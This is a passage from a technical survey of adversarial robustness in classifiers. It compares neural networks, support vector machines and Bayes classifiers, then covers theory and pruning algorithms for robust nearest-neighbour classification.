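| Classes | Bayes classifier | Radial support vector machine | Convolutional network | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling / not smiling | 3.14 | 2.23 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Eyeglasses / none | 3.89 | 2.39 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Heavy make-up / none | 3.07 | 2.36 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Digits 0 / 6 | 2.98 | 2.69 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
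| Digits 4 / 5 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 2.22 | 1.02 |

On the face images, the perturbations that fooled the networks were almost invisible, while those that fooled the support vector machine with a radial kernel were noticeable. Richardson and Weiss varied the networks' width, depth (from 10 to 20 layers), training time and number of training images (up to a million), and found no significant gain in robustness. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that trades accuracy for robustness. Only one value of that setting produced a robust network, and its accuracy was well below that of the Bayes classifier. A network was vulnerable even when the task was to tell apart noisy copies of two face images, where the best boundary is the plane halfway between the two images.

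The radial machine's accuracy was 100% on five of the datasets but as low as 86% on the others. Its robustness may also be overstated. On the eyeglasses data, it labelled every image correctly before the attack and 22% correctly afterwards, although the attacker could change the images without limit. A large enough change can turn any face into a different one, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples. However, when Richardson and Weiss repeated some of these tests with the stronger attack they had used on the networks, it needed perturbations of similar size.

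The ranking was the same on real images, for five attributes of the CelebA faces and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The radial machine was less accurate than the networks on these images, by 0.3 to 5 points on the faces and by 7% on average on CIFAR-10. Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real images, the networks' extra accuracy might come from fragile features that the Bayes classifier also uses.

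### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues looked for evidence that real images also allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured L-infinity distances between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes).

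| Dataset | Smallest distance between two training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, both distances are more than twice the attack size.

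The proof that a robust classifier then exists constructs one. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

and pick the class with the lowest score. An input has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r and each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. The function is also smooth, as no score changes by more than 1/r per unit of distance.

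Yang and colleagues then estimated how smooth trained networks were. For each test image, they searched within the attack size for the point where the outputs changed most relative to the distance moved, then averaged these ratios across images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average ratio of 426 and 0% accuracy under attack. A network with adversarial training had a ratio of 26 and 44% accuracy, and one trained with TRADES had a ratio of 13 and 49% accuracy.

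Smoothness near the training images did not fully carry over to new ones. The adversarially trained network kept about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images, 50 points more than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced such gaps. For a network trained with TRADES on SVHN, dropout cut the gap from 24 points to 6 and raised test accuracy under attack from 58% to 63%.

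The theorem requires whole classes to be far apart, but the measurements cover only samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. In high dimensions, their absence is weak evidence. Suppose that 50,000 images are plain grey with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each of 3,072 values, and that a coin toss decides each label. No classifier can then do better than 50%. Yet the closest two images with different labels would typically be about 0.38 apart, farther than the closest such pair in CIFAR-10, because two noisy images almost always differ a lot in at least one value. Real labels are not coin tosses, since networks predict 94% of them on CIFAR-10, but a gap in the sample is still compatible with some overlap between the classes, and so with a Bayes error above zero.

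### Too few examples

One explanation for fragile networks is that robustness takes more data than accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple model with two equally common classes. Inputs have d coordinates and follow a normal distribution with mean θ in one class and −θ in the other. The length of θ is √d, and the standard deviation in each coordinate is a small constant times d^(1/4). The Bayes classifier labels an input x by the sign of θ·x, and for large d it withstands L-infinity perturbations of 1/4 on almost every input.

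A learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it. With labels y of +1 and −1, one labelled example gives the estimate w = yx, and predicting the sign of w·x already has an error of at most 1%. Robustness takes more because of how errors in the weights add up. With n examples, the average of the yx is off by about σ/√n in each coordinate. An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can shift the score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When n is small, estimation errors dominate this sum, which is then around dσ/√n, while a typical score is around d. The attack therefore fails only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to

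ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method does much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every method's expected error under attack is almost 50%. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the same examples, subtracts it from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other, so that the two classes look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples.

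The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, as in a picture with only black and white pixels. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well. Adding a similar step to networks for MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, greatly reduced the number of examples they needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

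The same gap appears in recent theory about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) considers simplified transformers that read a few labelled examples along with the input to classify. They need one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible ordinary error, but a number proportional to √d to come equally close to the lowest possible robust error. Adversarially trained models in this setting lose some ordinary accuracy even with unlimited examples.

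A lack of data does not seem to explain the results of Richardson and Weiss, because the networks did not become more robust with more images and the radial machine did not fail on the same images. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, whose theorem concerns a different distribution and L-infinity attacks. Networks might still improve with far more than a million images. A shortage of data may matter more on CIFAR-10, where Schmidt and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

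### Fragile features that predict well

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data instead. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

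and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation,

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Ordinary training encourages a network to use any useful feature, robust or not. A network that relies on a useful but fragile feature is accurate, but an attacker can fool it by reversing that feature.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether networks can learn something useful from adversarial perturbations alone. It built a training set of slightly perturbed images, each labelled with the class that the perturbation made an ordinary network predict. A picture of a dog perturbed to be classified as a cat was labelled "cat", so the set looks mislabelled to a person. A new network was trained on this set and tested on normal, correctly labelled images. When the new labels were chosen at random, it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing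 gives 10%. When every original class had a fixed new label, so that what people see in the pictures pointed consistently to the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%. The network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for normal images.

In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features from the training images. For each image, they started from a different random image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it was close to that of the original. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

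Two later papers question how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if fragile features were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, and cited adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't use fragile features.

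Richardson and Weiss's networks were vulnerable even on data without the asymmetries that make a Bayes classifier fragile, and they read this as evidence against Ilyas and colleagues. But their data contain useful, fragile features. The linear support vector machine labelled 100% of the images correctly in all 15 datasets, yet perturbations with an average size of 0.58 fooled it on the smiling data. Its score is therefore a feature that predicts the label almost perfectly but that a small perturbation reverses. The networks may have relied on similar features, although nobody seems to have run the relabelling test on these datasets.

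The results in the table are consistent with the theory that fragile features are available and nothing in ordinary training discourages their use, but not with the stronger claim that accuracy requires them, because the Bayes classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust classifier in the table. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and ordinary training produces a fragile one.

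### What the training method prefers

When many rules fit the data, the training method determines which one the network learns. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a test of this by Gilmer and colleagues, who used two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 as the classes. The best rule is to classify points by their distance from the centre, which withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were wrong because they ended inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one.

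High dimensions make this possible. The ellipsoid consists of the points where Σ αᵢxᵢ² = 1. For a random point at distance R from the centre, this sum is close to R² times the average of the αᵢ. Almost every point therefore gets the right label if the average is comfortably between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1, whatever the individual values are. But if one αᵢ is 1.2, the points where that axis meets the inner sphere are outside the ellipsoid and get the wrong label. Random points almost never fall near an axis, so training does little to correct the error.

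*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent can learn a fragile classifier even when a robust one is available. The data form k clusters, whose centres can be pictured as lying at right angles to one another, each at distance √d from the origin. A robust classifier could compare an input with each centre separately and withstand perturbations of order √d. Gradient descent instead combines the centres of each class into an average, and perturbations of order √(d/k) reduce the resulting network's accuracy to almost zero.

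A simplified version with a single weight vector w shows why. Here w is the sum of the centres of one class minus the sum of the others, and its length is √(kd). At any centre |w·x| = d, so the distance from there to the boundary is d/√(kd) = √(d/k). An attacker can add a little of every centre of the other class at once, and each addition moves the score towards that class.

Richardson and Weiss's images also come from clusters, with 25 patches per class for the digits and more in total for the faces. The networks fell further short of the Bayes classifier on the faces, as this account would predict. The match is loose, though, because faces and digits differ in many other ways and the theorem doesn't cover deep convolutional networks.

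*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) makes the most recent comparison with a known optimum, using points in a plane for which the Bayes classifier has an accuracy of 80%. Both labels are equally likely in a central square, so a Bayes classifier can put its boundary anywhere inside it. Ordinary training gave the highest accuracy without an attacker and the lowest under every attack tested. Penalising the classifier's total variation, which is roughly the length of its boundary, gave higher accuracy without an attacker than adversarial training did, and more robustness to L2 and small L-infinity attacks. Adversarial training was slightly better against larger L-infinity attacks. Here too, the learned classifier depended on the training method, even in two dimensions.

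Such results can also arise partly because the Bayes and r-optimal rules differ. But, as in one dimension, the two rules agree under moderate L2 attacks if the classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. Any lack of robustness relative to the best possible rule is then a failure of learning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the case where one class is rarer. The r-optimal rule then assigns even fewer inputs to that class than the Bayes classifier does.

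Of the three explanations, the training method's bias toward certain rules best fits Richardson and Weiss's data. If this explanation is right, a different method can find a robust rule from the same images, and giving the same method more images may not help. But it is less specific than the others because it doesn't identify which part of training is responsible. A bias toward large margins wasn't sufficient for robustness, since the linear support vector machine has one too and was the most fragile of all. Robustness also required a boundary that could bend around the data.

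### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network is a different thing from the Bayes classifier, despite the name. It starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights ω and uses Bayes' rule to update this to a posterior distribution given the training data D. It then averages the predictions of all possible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω.

The Bayes classifier uses the true label probabilities, so it doesn't depend on weights, a prior or training data. A Bayesian neural network can be far from the Bayes classifier if its prior is poor or it has little training data.

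The two also differ in what they are uncertain about. In the example on the line, an input at 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, and no further data would change that. An input at 100 almost certainly belongs to class 1, but a Bayesian network that has seen no data near 100 may be unsure, since networks that agree on the training data can disagree there. The information that a label would provide about the weights measures this second kind of uncertainty:

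I = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is the entropy, which is highest for a probability of 1/2. If half the networks are certain of class 0 and half of class 1, I is one bit. If they all give a probability of 1/2, I is zero.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, use this uncertainty as a defence. They count an input as adversarial only if the model gives it a confident answer, meaning a probability above 1 − ε for some class, with ε = 0.1 for instance. Their theorem has two conditions:

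- The network is certain and correct on every training example, and on every version of it under transformations that preserve the label, such as shifts of an image.
- Outside small balls around all these points, I is larger than H(ε).

Because the prediction is continuous and is exactly 0 or 1 at each training point, there is a ball around each point in which the prediction stays within ε of that value and the label is correct. Outside the balls, the entropy of the average prediction is at least I, which is greater than H(ε), so the probability lies between ε and 1 − ε. The network is therefore confident only where its label is correct.

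Gal and Smith stress that they don't prove such a network exists. The second condition assumes much of the conclusion, and the balls may be tiny. An attacker can still change the predicted label outside them, which would lower astuteness as usually measured, even though the network's uncertainty is high there. The transformations also have to cover nearly all the variation in the data, or the network would reject most new inputs. This is easy on the concentric spheres, where a rotation-invariant network needs only one example from each sphere, but nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label of a photograph.

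Averaging over the weights is hard too. The most accurate method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws weights from the posterior by simulating a moving particle, but it is too slow for large networks and datasets. Gal and Smith used it on 5,000 generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. L-infinity perturbations of 0.1 fooled the averaged network on 14% of images and an ordinary one on 52%. But random noise of the same size changed the averaged network's label on 10% of images and the ordinary network's on only 3%. The attack on the averaged network also drew new weights for each gradient, which makes the gradient erratic. An attack that averaged over many draws at every step might have fooled it more often.

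Practical networks use approximations that need less computation, such as leaving dropout on during prediction and averaging the outputs. Gal and Smith found "holes" in the uncertainty of these networks, places far from the data where the network was still confident. They searched for these holes without using gradients and produced meaningless images that the network classified with high confidence. Combining several dropout networks closed some of the holes.

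The later paper *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) doesn't treat averaging over weights as a sufficient defence. Its undefended baseline is a Bayesian network with ordinary training, and it adds attacked inputs when training the versions meant to be robust.

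## When are nearest-neighbour classifiers as robust as the Bayes classifier?

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have no weights to train, so gradient descent cannot lead them to a fragile rule. Whether they are as robust as the Bayes classifier depends on k, the number of neighbours that vote. Wang and colleagues proved that if k stays fixed as the training set grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever the labels are uncertain, but that if k grows fast enough, the classifier becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is. The k this requires is too large for most real datasets, so they also designed a classifier that removes some of the training examples and then uses only the single nearest neighbour.

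### Three sources of robustness

Statisticians divide a model's error into bias, which remains however much data the model gets, and variance, which comes from the particular sample it learned from. Wang and colleagues divide robustness in a similar way. Let A(Sₙ) be the classifier that a training procedure A produces from a sample Sₙ of n examples. Distributional robustness is the share of inputs that have a robustness radius of at least r when the data are unlimited:

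lim (n → ∞) E[ P( ρ(A(Sₙ), x) ≥ r ) ].

Finite-sample robustness is the same share for a given sample size n, usually stated as a bound that holds for most samples. Algorithmic robustness describes how robustness differs between training procedures.

In the example with a small but precise second feature, the distribution makes the Bayes classifier fragile. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues is about sample size. The networks of Richardson and Weiss stayed fragile on data that allow a robust rule, which suggests that the algorithm was the cause. But these categories overlap, because the limit above depends on the procedure A as well as on the data. If η = 0.9 everywhere, the Bayes classifier always predicts 1 and no perturbation changes its prediction, while the one-nearest-neighbour classifier has a distributional robustness of zero on the same data. Low distributional robustness therefore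 doesn't prove that the data cause the fragility.

### A fixed number of neighbours

The theorem for fixed k applies at any input x in the range of the data that meets three conditions:

- The inputs have a probability density, so no region of zero volume has positive probability.
- The label at x is uncertain, meaning that η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1.
- η is continuous near x.

The robustness radius of the k-nearest-neighbour classifier at x then converges to zero in probability, meaning that the probability that the radius exceeds any fixed positive distance goes to zero as n grows.

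To prove this, Wang and colleagues place many non-overlapping balls in a small region around x. With enough data, every ball contains at least k training examples, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it. No two centres share a neighbour, so their votes are independent. Since η is strictly between 0 and 1 near x, each centre has some fixed chance that its neighbours are all labelled 1, and some fixed chance that they are all labelled 0. With enough balls, both cases almost certainly occur somewhere. One of those two centres therefore gets a different label from x, and an attacker can move x there. The argument works for a region of any size, so the robustness radius tends to zero.

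In a region where η = 0.9, a new input x has the label 1 with probability 0.9, and so does its nearest neighbour. The two labels agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the accuracy of one-nearest-neighbour approaches 82% there, compared with 90% for the Bayes classifier. If 100 points close to x each have a different nearest neighbour, one-nearest-neighbour predicts 1 at all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. An attacker can therefore almost certainly find one that is classified as 0, and with more data, such points lie ever closer to x.

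A larger fixed k improves the accuracy without changing the limit of the radius. With k = 11, the vote is wrong only if at least six of the eleven neighbours have the label 0, which has probability 0.0003. The accuracy rises to 89.98%, almost that of the Bayes classifier. But with enough data, there are 20,000 separate groups of eleven neighbours within any distance of x, however small, and the chance that none of them votes for 0 is only 0.3%. This classifier resembles the copy of the Bayes classifier with wrong labels on narrow strips.

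The theorem gives no rate at which the radius shrinks, and in many dimensions it shrinks very slowly. If the data fill a d-dimensional space, the distance from a point to its nearest training example is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. This factor is 4 in a plane and 1,024 in ten dimensions, and in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image it has 237 digits. Real images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Wang and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for data on a curved surface of lower dimension. Even so, datasets of ordinary size may be far from the limit.

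A fixed k can be enough where the labels are certain. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prove that the classifier eventually has a robustness radius of at least r at x if η is always 1, or always 0, in the neighbourhoods of all points within r of x. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) extends this to whole distributions. If the classes are well separated, nearest-neighbour classifiers converge to a classifier with the best possible accuracy and robustness, whereas histograms, which cut the space into cells and label each cell, do not. This separation rules out labelling errors. If annotators mislabel a random 1% of the examples, η falls from 1 to 0.99, and the fixed-k theorem applies again. With k = 1, a single wrong label nearby can change the prediction, and the chance that 500 nearby examples include no wrong label is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%.

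### A growing number of neighbours

The second theorem needs a precise description of the inputs that lie deep inside one class. Wang and colleagues define the probability radius r_p(x) as the radius of the smallest ball around x that has probability p. If p is slightly more than k/n, this ball very probably contains the k nearest training examples. An input x is in the r-robust interior of class 1, with margin Δ, if

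η(x″) > 1/2 + Δ for every x″ within r_p(x′) of x′, for every x′ within r of x.

Here x′ is a point an attacker could move the input to, and x″ is a point where one of the neighbours of x′ could be. The interior of class 0 is defined the same way, but with η(x″) < 1/2 − Δ.

When p and Δ are both zero, the condition only requires η to stay on one side of 1/2 within r of x, and the Bayes classifier then has a robustness radius of at least r at x. The classifier's astuteness is the probability that an input falls in the interior of its own class. For the two bell curves on a line, the interior of class 1 at r = 0.5 starts at x = 0.5, which gives the astuteness of 69.1% found earlier. A margin of Δ = 0.1 requires η to exceed 0.6, which happens above x = 0.2, so the interior starts at 0.7 and contains 61.7% of the inputs of class 1. A positive p shrinks the interior a little more.

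The theorem states that if k is at least of the order of

√(d n log n),

then with high probability the k-nearest-neighbour classifier has a robustness radius of at least r throughout the interior. As n grows, p and Δ can both tend to zero. If η is reasonably smooth, the region where the classifier is robust then approaches the region where the Bayes classifier is robust. An analogous theorem covers astuteness.

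For accuracy alone, k can grow much more slowly. Nearest-neighbour classifiers were already known to approach the accuracy of the Bayes classifier if k tends to infinity while k/n tends to zero. The vote is rarely wrong at a random test input, but an attacker who knows the training set can search for places where it is wrong. Robustness therefore requires the vote to be right at every point within the attacker's reach at the same time, a property known as uniform convergence.

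This requirement is where the square root comes from. Consider all balls in a d-dimensional space at once. In every one of them, the share of the sample that lies in the ball and has the label 1 is typically within about √(d log n / n) of the true probability. But a ball with k neighbours holds only a share k/n of the sample. The error in its vote can therefore be as large as

√(d log n / n) ÷ (k/n) = √(d n log n) / k,

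which is small only if k is much larger than √(d n log n).

The formula demands very large neighbourhoods in high dimensions, even leaving aside the constants in the theorem.

| Dimensions | Training examples | √(d n log n) | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 174 | 9% |
| 784 | 2,000 | 3,450 | more than all of it |
| 784 | 60,000 | 22,700 | 38% |
| 784 | 1.1 million | 110,000 | 10% |
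| 784 | 150 million | 1.5 million | 1% |

The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, about 6,000 of each digit. A neighbourhood of 22,700 images would include at least four different digits, so the vote would no longer reflect the input's surroundings. Wang and colleagues consider this k too high for practical use, since a larger k also requires more data and a longer running time.

They left open whether robustness requires so many neighbours. It doesn't when the dimension d is fixed and n is large. The set of k nearest neighbours changes only when a point crosses a flat boundary halfway between two training examples. The roughly n²/2 such boundaries divide the space into at most about n^(2d) regions, each with its own set of neighbours. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the vote in any one region differs from its expected value by more than t with probability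 at most 2e^(−2kt²). Adding up these probabilities shows that, with high probability, all the votes are within t of their expected values if k is somewhat larger than (d log n)/t², which grows only with the logarithm of n. For 2,000 points in a plane and t = 0.45, a tolerance that is small enough only where labels are nearly certain, this is about 75 neighbours. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, it is about 43,000, so the better rate does not help with the digits.

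A large k does not make a nearest-neighbour classifier more robust than the Bayes classifier either. In the two-feature example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that satisfies the theorem's conditions would approach the Bayes classifier's fragile rule.

### Removing training examples

A simple calculation shows when a single neighbour is enough. Suppose that the nearest training example with the predicted label is at distance a from an input, and the nearest example with the other label is at distance b. A perturbation of size t changes each distance by at most t, so the prediction cannot change as long as a + t < b − t, that is, as long as

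t < (b − a)/2.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is robust when a test input lies close to the training data and examples with different labels lie far apart. Most training sets contain some pairs of nearby examples with different labels, so Wang and colleagues remove examples until no such pairs remain.

Keeping the largest r-separated subset would do this with the fewest removals, but they found that this subset is unstable even for large samples. If an isolated 0 and an isolated 1 are less than r apart, for instance, removing either one leaves equally many examples, and the choice determines the label of everything around them. Their algorithm therefore first identifies the examples that must stay. It takes a radius r, a margin Δ and an allowed failure probability δ, and works in four steps:

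1. For every training example, average the labels of its k nearest training examples, where k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the average clearly favours one label, that is the example's confident label. Otherwise the example has none.
2. Mark an example as one that must stay if its own label matches its confident label and all training examples within r of it have that same confident label.
3. Find the largest r-separated subset of the training set that includes all the marked examples.
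4. Give each new input the label of its nearest neighbour in this subset.

Step 3 always has a solution, because two marked examples with different labels cannot be within r of each other. Finding the largest subset is a matching problem, similar to the one Bhagoji and colleagues used for their limit on robustness. Two examples are linked if they have different labels and are at most r apart. The algorithm has to remove at least one example from every linked pair without removing a marked example. Because links only run between the two classes, there are efficient methods for finding the smallest set of examples to remove.

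With n = 2,000, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.45, the vote in step 1 uses about 157 neighbours. With 60,000 examples it would use about 207, regardless of the number of pixels, compared with 22,700 from the earlier formula. So few are enough because the algorithm takes votes only at the n training examples, so only those votes have to be right, whereas a large-k classifier takes a vote wherever an attacker moves the input.

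Suppose that 97% of the examples in a region are labelled 1 and the rest are scattered 0s. Ordinary one-nearest-neighbour predicts 0 in a small area around each 0, which gives an attacker many targets. Under the new algorithm, every vote well inside the region favours 1. The algorithm marks the examples labelled 1 and removes the 0s, because their labels differ from their confident labels and they lie within r of marked examples. One-nearest-neighbour on the remaining examples then predicts 1 throughout the region. A margin as wide as Δ = 0.45 limits this protection, because the vote is only guaranteed to be right where one label has a probability of at least 95%. In the region where η = 0.9, the guarantee would require a smaller Δ and therefore more neighbours. For Δ = 0.3 and 2,000 examples, the formula gives 353 neighbours.

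Wang and colleagues guarantee that this classifier is robust at an input if two conditions hold for a small distance τ. First, the input must lie in the interior of a class at radius r + τ, with margin Δ. Second, the data must be dense enough that a training example falls within τ of the input, which requires the ball of radius τ around the input to have probability at least on the order of (d log n)/n. Ordinary one-nearest-neighbour needs η to be exactly 0 or 1, but this classifier only needs η to be far enough from 1/2.

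Under these conditions there is very probably a marked example within τ of the input. All remaining examples with the other label are more than r from that marked example. If an attacker moves the input by t, its distance to the marked example is at most t + τ, and its distance to any example with the other label is more than r − t − τ. The label is therefore safe for

t < r/2 − τ.

The July 2018 version of the paper gives the guaranteed radius as r − 2τ, which is twice as large as this argument supports. A later version corrects a mistake that a reader found in the proof of the relevant lemma. Anyone who wants protection against perturbations of size s can compensate by running the algorithm with r = 2(s + τ), but a larger r leaves fewer inputs deep enough inside a class to meet the first condition.

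The density condition is harder to satisfy in high dimensions. The guarantee is empty unless τ is less than half of r, so the input must be less than half as far from the nearest marked example as that example is from the other class. A few thousand images rarely cover a 784-dimensional space that closely.

### Experiments on three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three two-class tasks. Halfmoon is an artificial dataset in which the classes form two interlocking crescents in a plane. MNIST 1v7 consists of handwritten 1s and 7s. In Abalone, the task is to predict from physical measurements whether a shellfish is older than 12.5 years (10.5 in the July 2018 version). Wang and colleagues set Δ to 0.45 and δ to 0.1 and chose r on separate validation data.

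They compared the algorithm with ordinary one-nearest-neighbour and two versions of adversarial training adapted to nearest neighbours. The first version added to the training set an adversarial copy of every training example, made with the attack used in the test. The second added a copy of every example for each attack in the experiment.

In the white-box tests, the attacker used one of two methods. The direct attack finds the nearest training example with a different label and moves the input towards it by the allowed distance. (The printed formula moves the input away from that example, apparently because of a reversed sign.) The kernel substitute attack replaces the nearest-neighbour vote with a smooth average of all training labels that gives closer examples more weight. This average has a usable gradient, so the attacker can take a single step in the direction given by the signs of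 the gradient's components and test the result on the real classifier.

| Dataset | Dimensions | Training examples | Test examples | New algorithm against the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | More accurate at every attack size |
| Abalone | 7 | 500 | 100 | More accurate at every attack size |
| MNIST 1v7 | 784 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Slightly less accurate under small attacks, more accurate under large ones |

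The direct attack generally reduced accuracy more than the kernel attack. Wang and colleagues also ran black-box tests. The attacker started with some data from the same distribution and used the classifier's predictions to train a substitute, either a kernel classifier or a neural network. The attacker then tried adversarial examples made for the substitute on the real classifier. These attacks were weaker than the white-box ones for all four classifiers. Kernel substitutes worked better than neural networks, probably because they are more similar to nearest-neighbour classifiers. The new algorithm again did better than the baselines on Halfmoon and Abalone, and again did worse on MNIST at small attack sizes when the substitute was a neural network.

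Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result on MNIST to the small number of images relative to the number of pixels. This is consistent with their theory, which offers no guarantee where the data are sparse. The choice of the radius r may also have contributed. For every method with a radius, they selected the value with the highest validation accuracy against the largest attack in the experiment. A value chosen for large attacks can remove examples that would have helped with unperturbed or slightly perturbed images.

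The attacks were simple even by the standards of 2018, so the accuracies they produced may be well above the true astuteness. The direct attack moves only towards the nearest example with a different label, which is not always the shortest way to change the prediction. For example, suppose an input at (0, 0) has its nearest training example at (−0.6, 0), with label 1, and the only examples with label 0 are at (0, 1) and (1.02, 0). The direct attack moves towards (0, 1), because it is slightly nearer, and changes the prediction after a distance of 0.32. Moving towards (1.02, 0) changes it after 0.21. A test with the direct attack at size 0.3 would therefore count this input as robust when it is not.

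Without a general method for certifying robustness, Wang and colleagues relied on these attacks. For classifiers with a single neighbour, however, the bound (b − a)/2 is a certificate, and computing it only requires finding the two nearest examples. Here it gives 0.2, slightly below the true radius of 0.21. All four classifiers in the experiments use a single neighbour, so the same calculation on every test input would have given a lower bound on their astuteness.

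The comparison also leaves out adversarially trained neural networks, the strongest alternative at the time. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) later tested several other nearest-neighbour defences with a stronger gradient-based attack. All of them could look robust under weaker attacks, but none was more robust than an adversarially trained network under the stronger one.

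## What should a nearest-neighbour defence converge to instead?

The 2018 algorithm of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust, which may be in few places or none. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* gives an extreme example where η swings above and below 1/2 so quickly that every input lies within r of points with both Bayes labels. The Bayes classifier then has an astuteness of zero, while a rule that always predicts 1 has an astuteness of 50%. Chaudhuri's group therefore changed the target, first to the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible astuteness at radius r, and later to a version of the Bayes classifier that also specifies labels outside the data.

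The choice of target matters in milder cases too. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Between 7.5 and 12.5 the label is 0 with probability 60%, and everywhere else it is always 1. The Bayes classifier predicts 0 in the middle stretch and is right on 90% of inputs, but at r = 1 its astuteness is only 74%. Always predicting 1 is right on 85% of inputs, and no perturbation changes the prediction, so its astuteness is also 85%, the highest possible here. With enough data and a small margin, the 2018 algorithm keeps the 0s in the centre of the middle stretch, because the Bayes classifier is robust there, so it does not learn to always predict 1.

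### Adversarial pruning

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, propose a simpler procedure called adversarial pruning. It removes as few training examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. It does not protect any examples from removal in advance. Any non-parametric classifier can then learn from the rest.

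Suppose six training examples lie on a line, with label 0 at 0, 1 and 5, and label 1 at 4, 6 and 7.5. For r = 1, examples with different labels must be at least 2 apart, so the example at 5 conflicts with those at 4 and 6. Pruning removes the example at 5, because keeping it would mean removing the other two. Before pruning, the one-nearest-neighbour prediction changed at 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Afterwards it changes only at 2.5, so the robustness radius of an input at 4.2 rises from 0.3 to 1.7. However, a new input near 5 with the label 0 will now be misclassified.

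The r-optimal classifier solves the same problem for the whole distribution. Let S₁ and S₀ be the regions where a classifier robustly predicts 1 and 0. These regions must be at least 2r apart, because no point can have two labels. Finding the r-optimal classifier therefore means choosing S₁ and S₀ to maximise

P(x in S₁ and y = 1) + P(x in S₀ and y = 0), with S₁ and S₀ at least 2r apart.

The classifier then assigns each region's label to every point within r of that region. If we replace the probabilities with counts of training examples, we get adversarial pruning. In the example with the middle stretch, pruning removes the 0s, which are 15% of the data, and leaves the 1s.

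With two labels, a matching algorithm finds the smallest set of examples to remove, as in the 2018 method. With three or more labels, finding that set is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method keeps the remaining examples far enough apart and removes at most twice as many as necessary.

### Tests on neighbours, trees and forests

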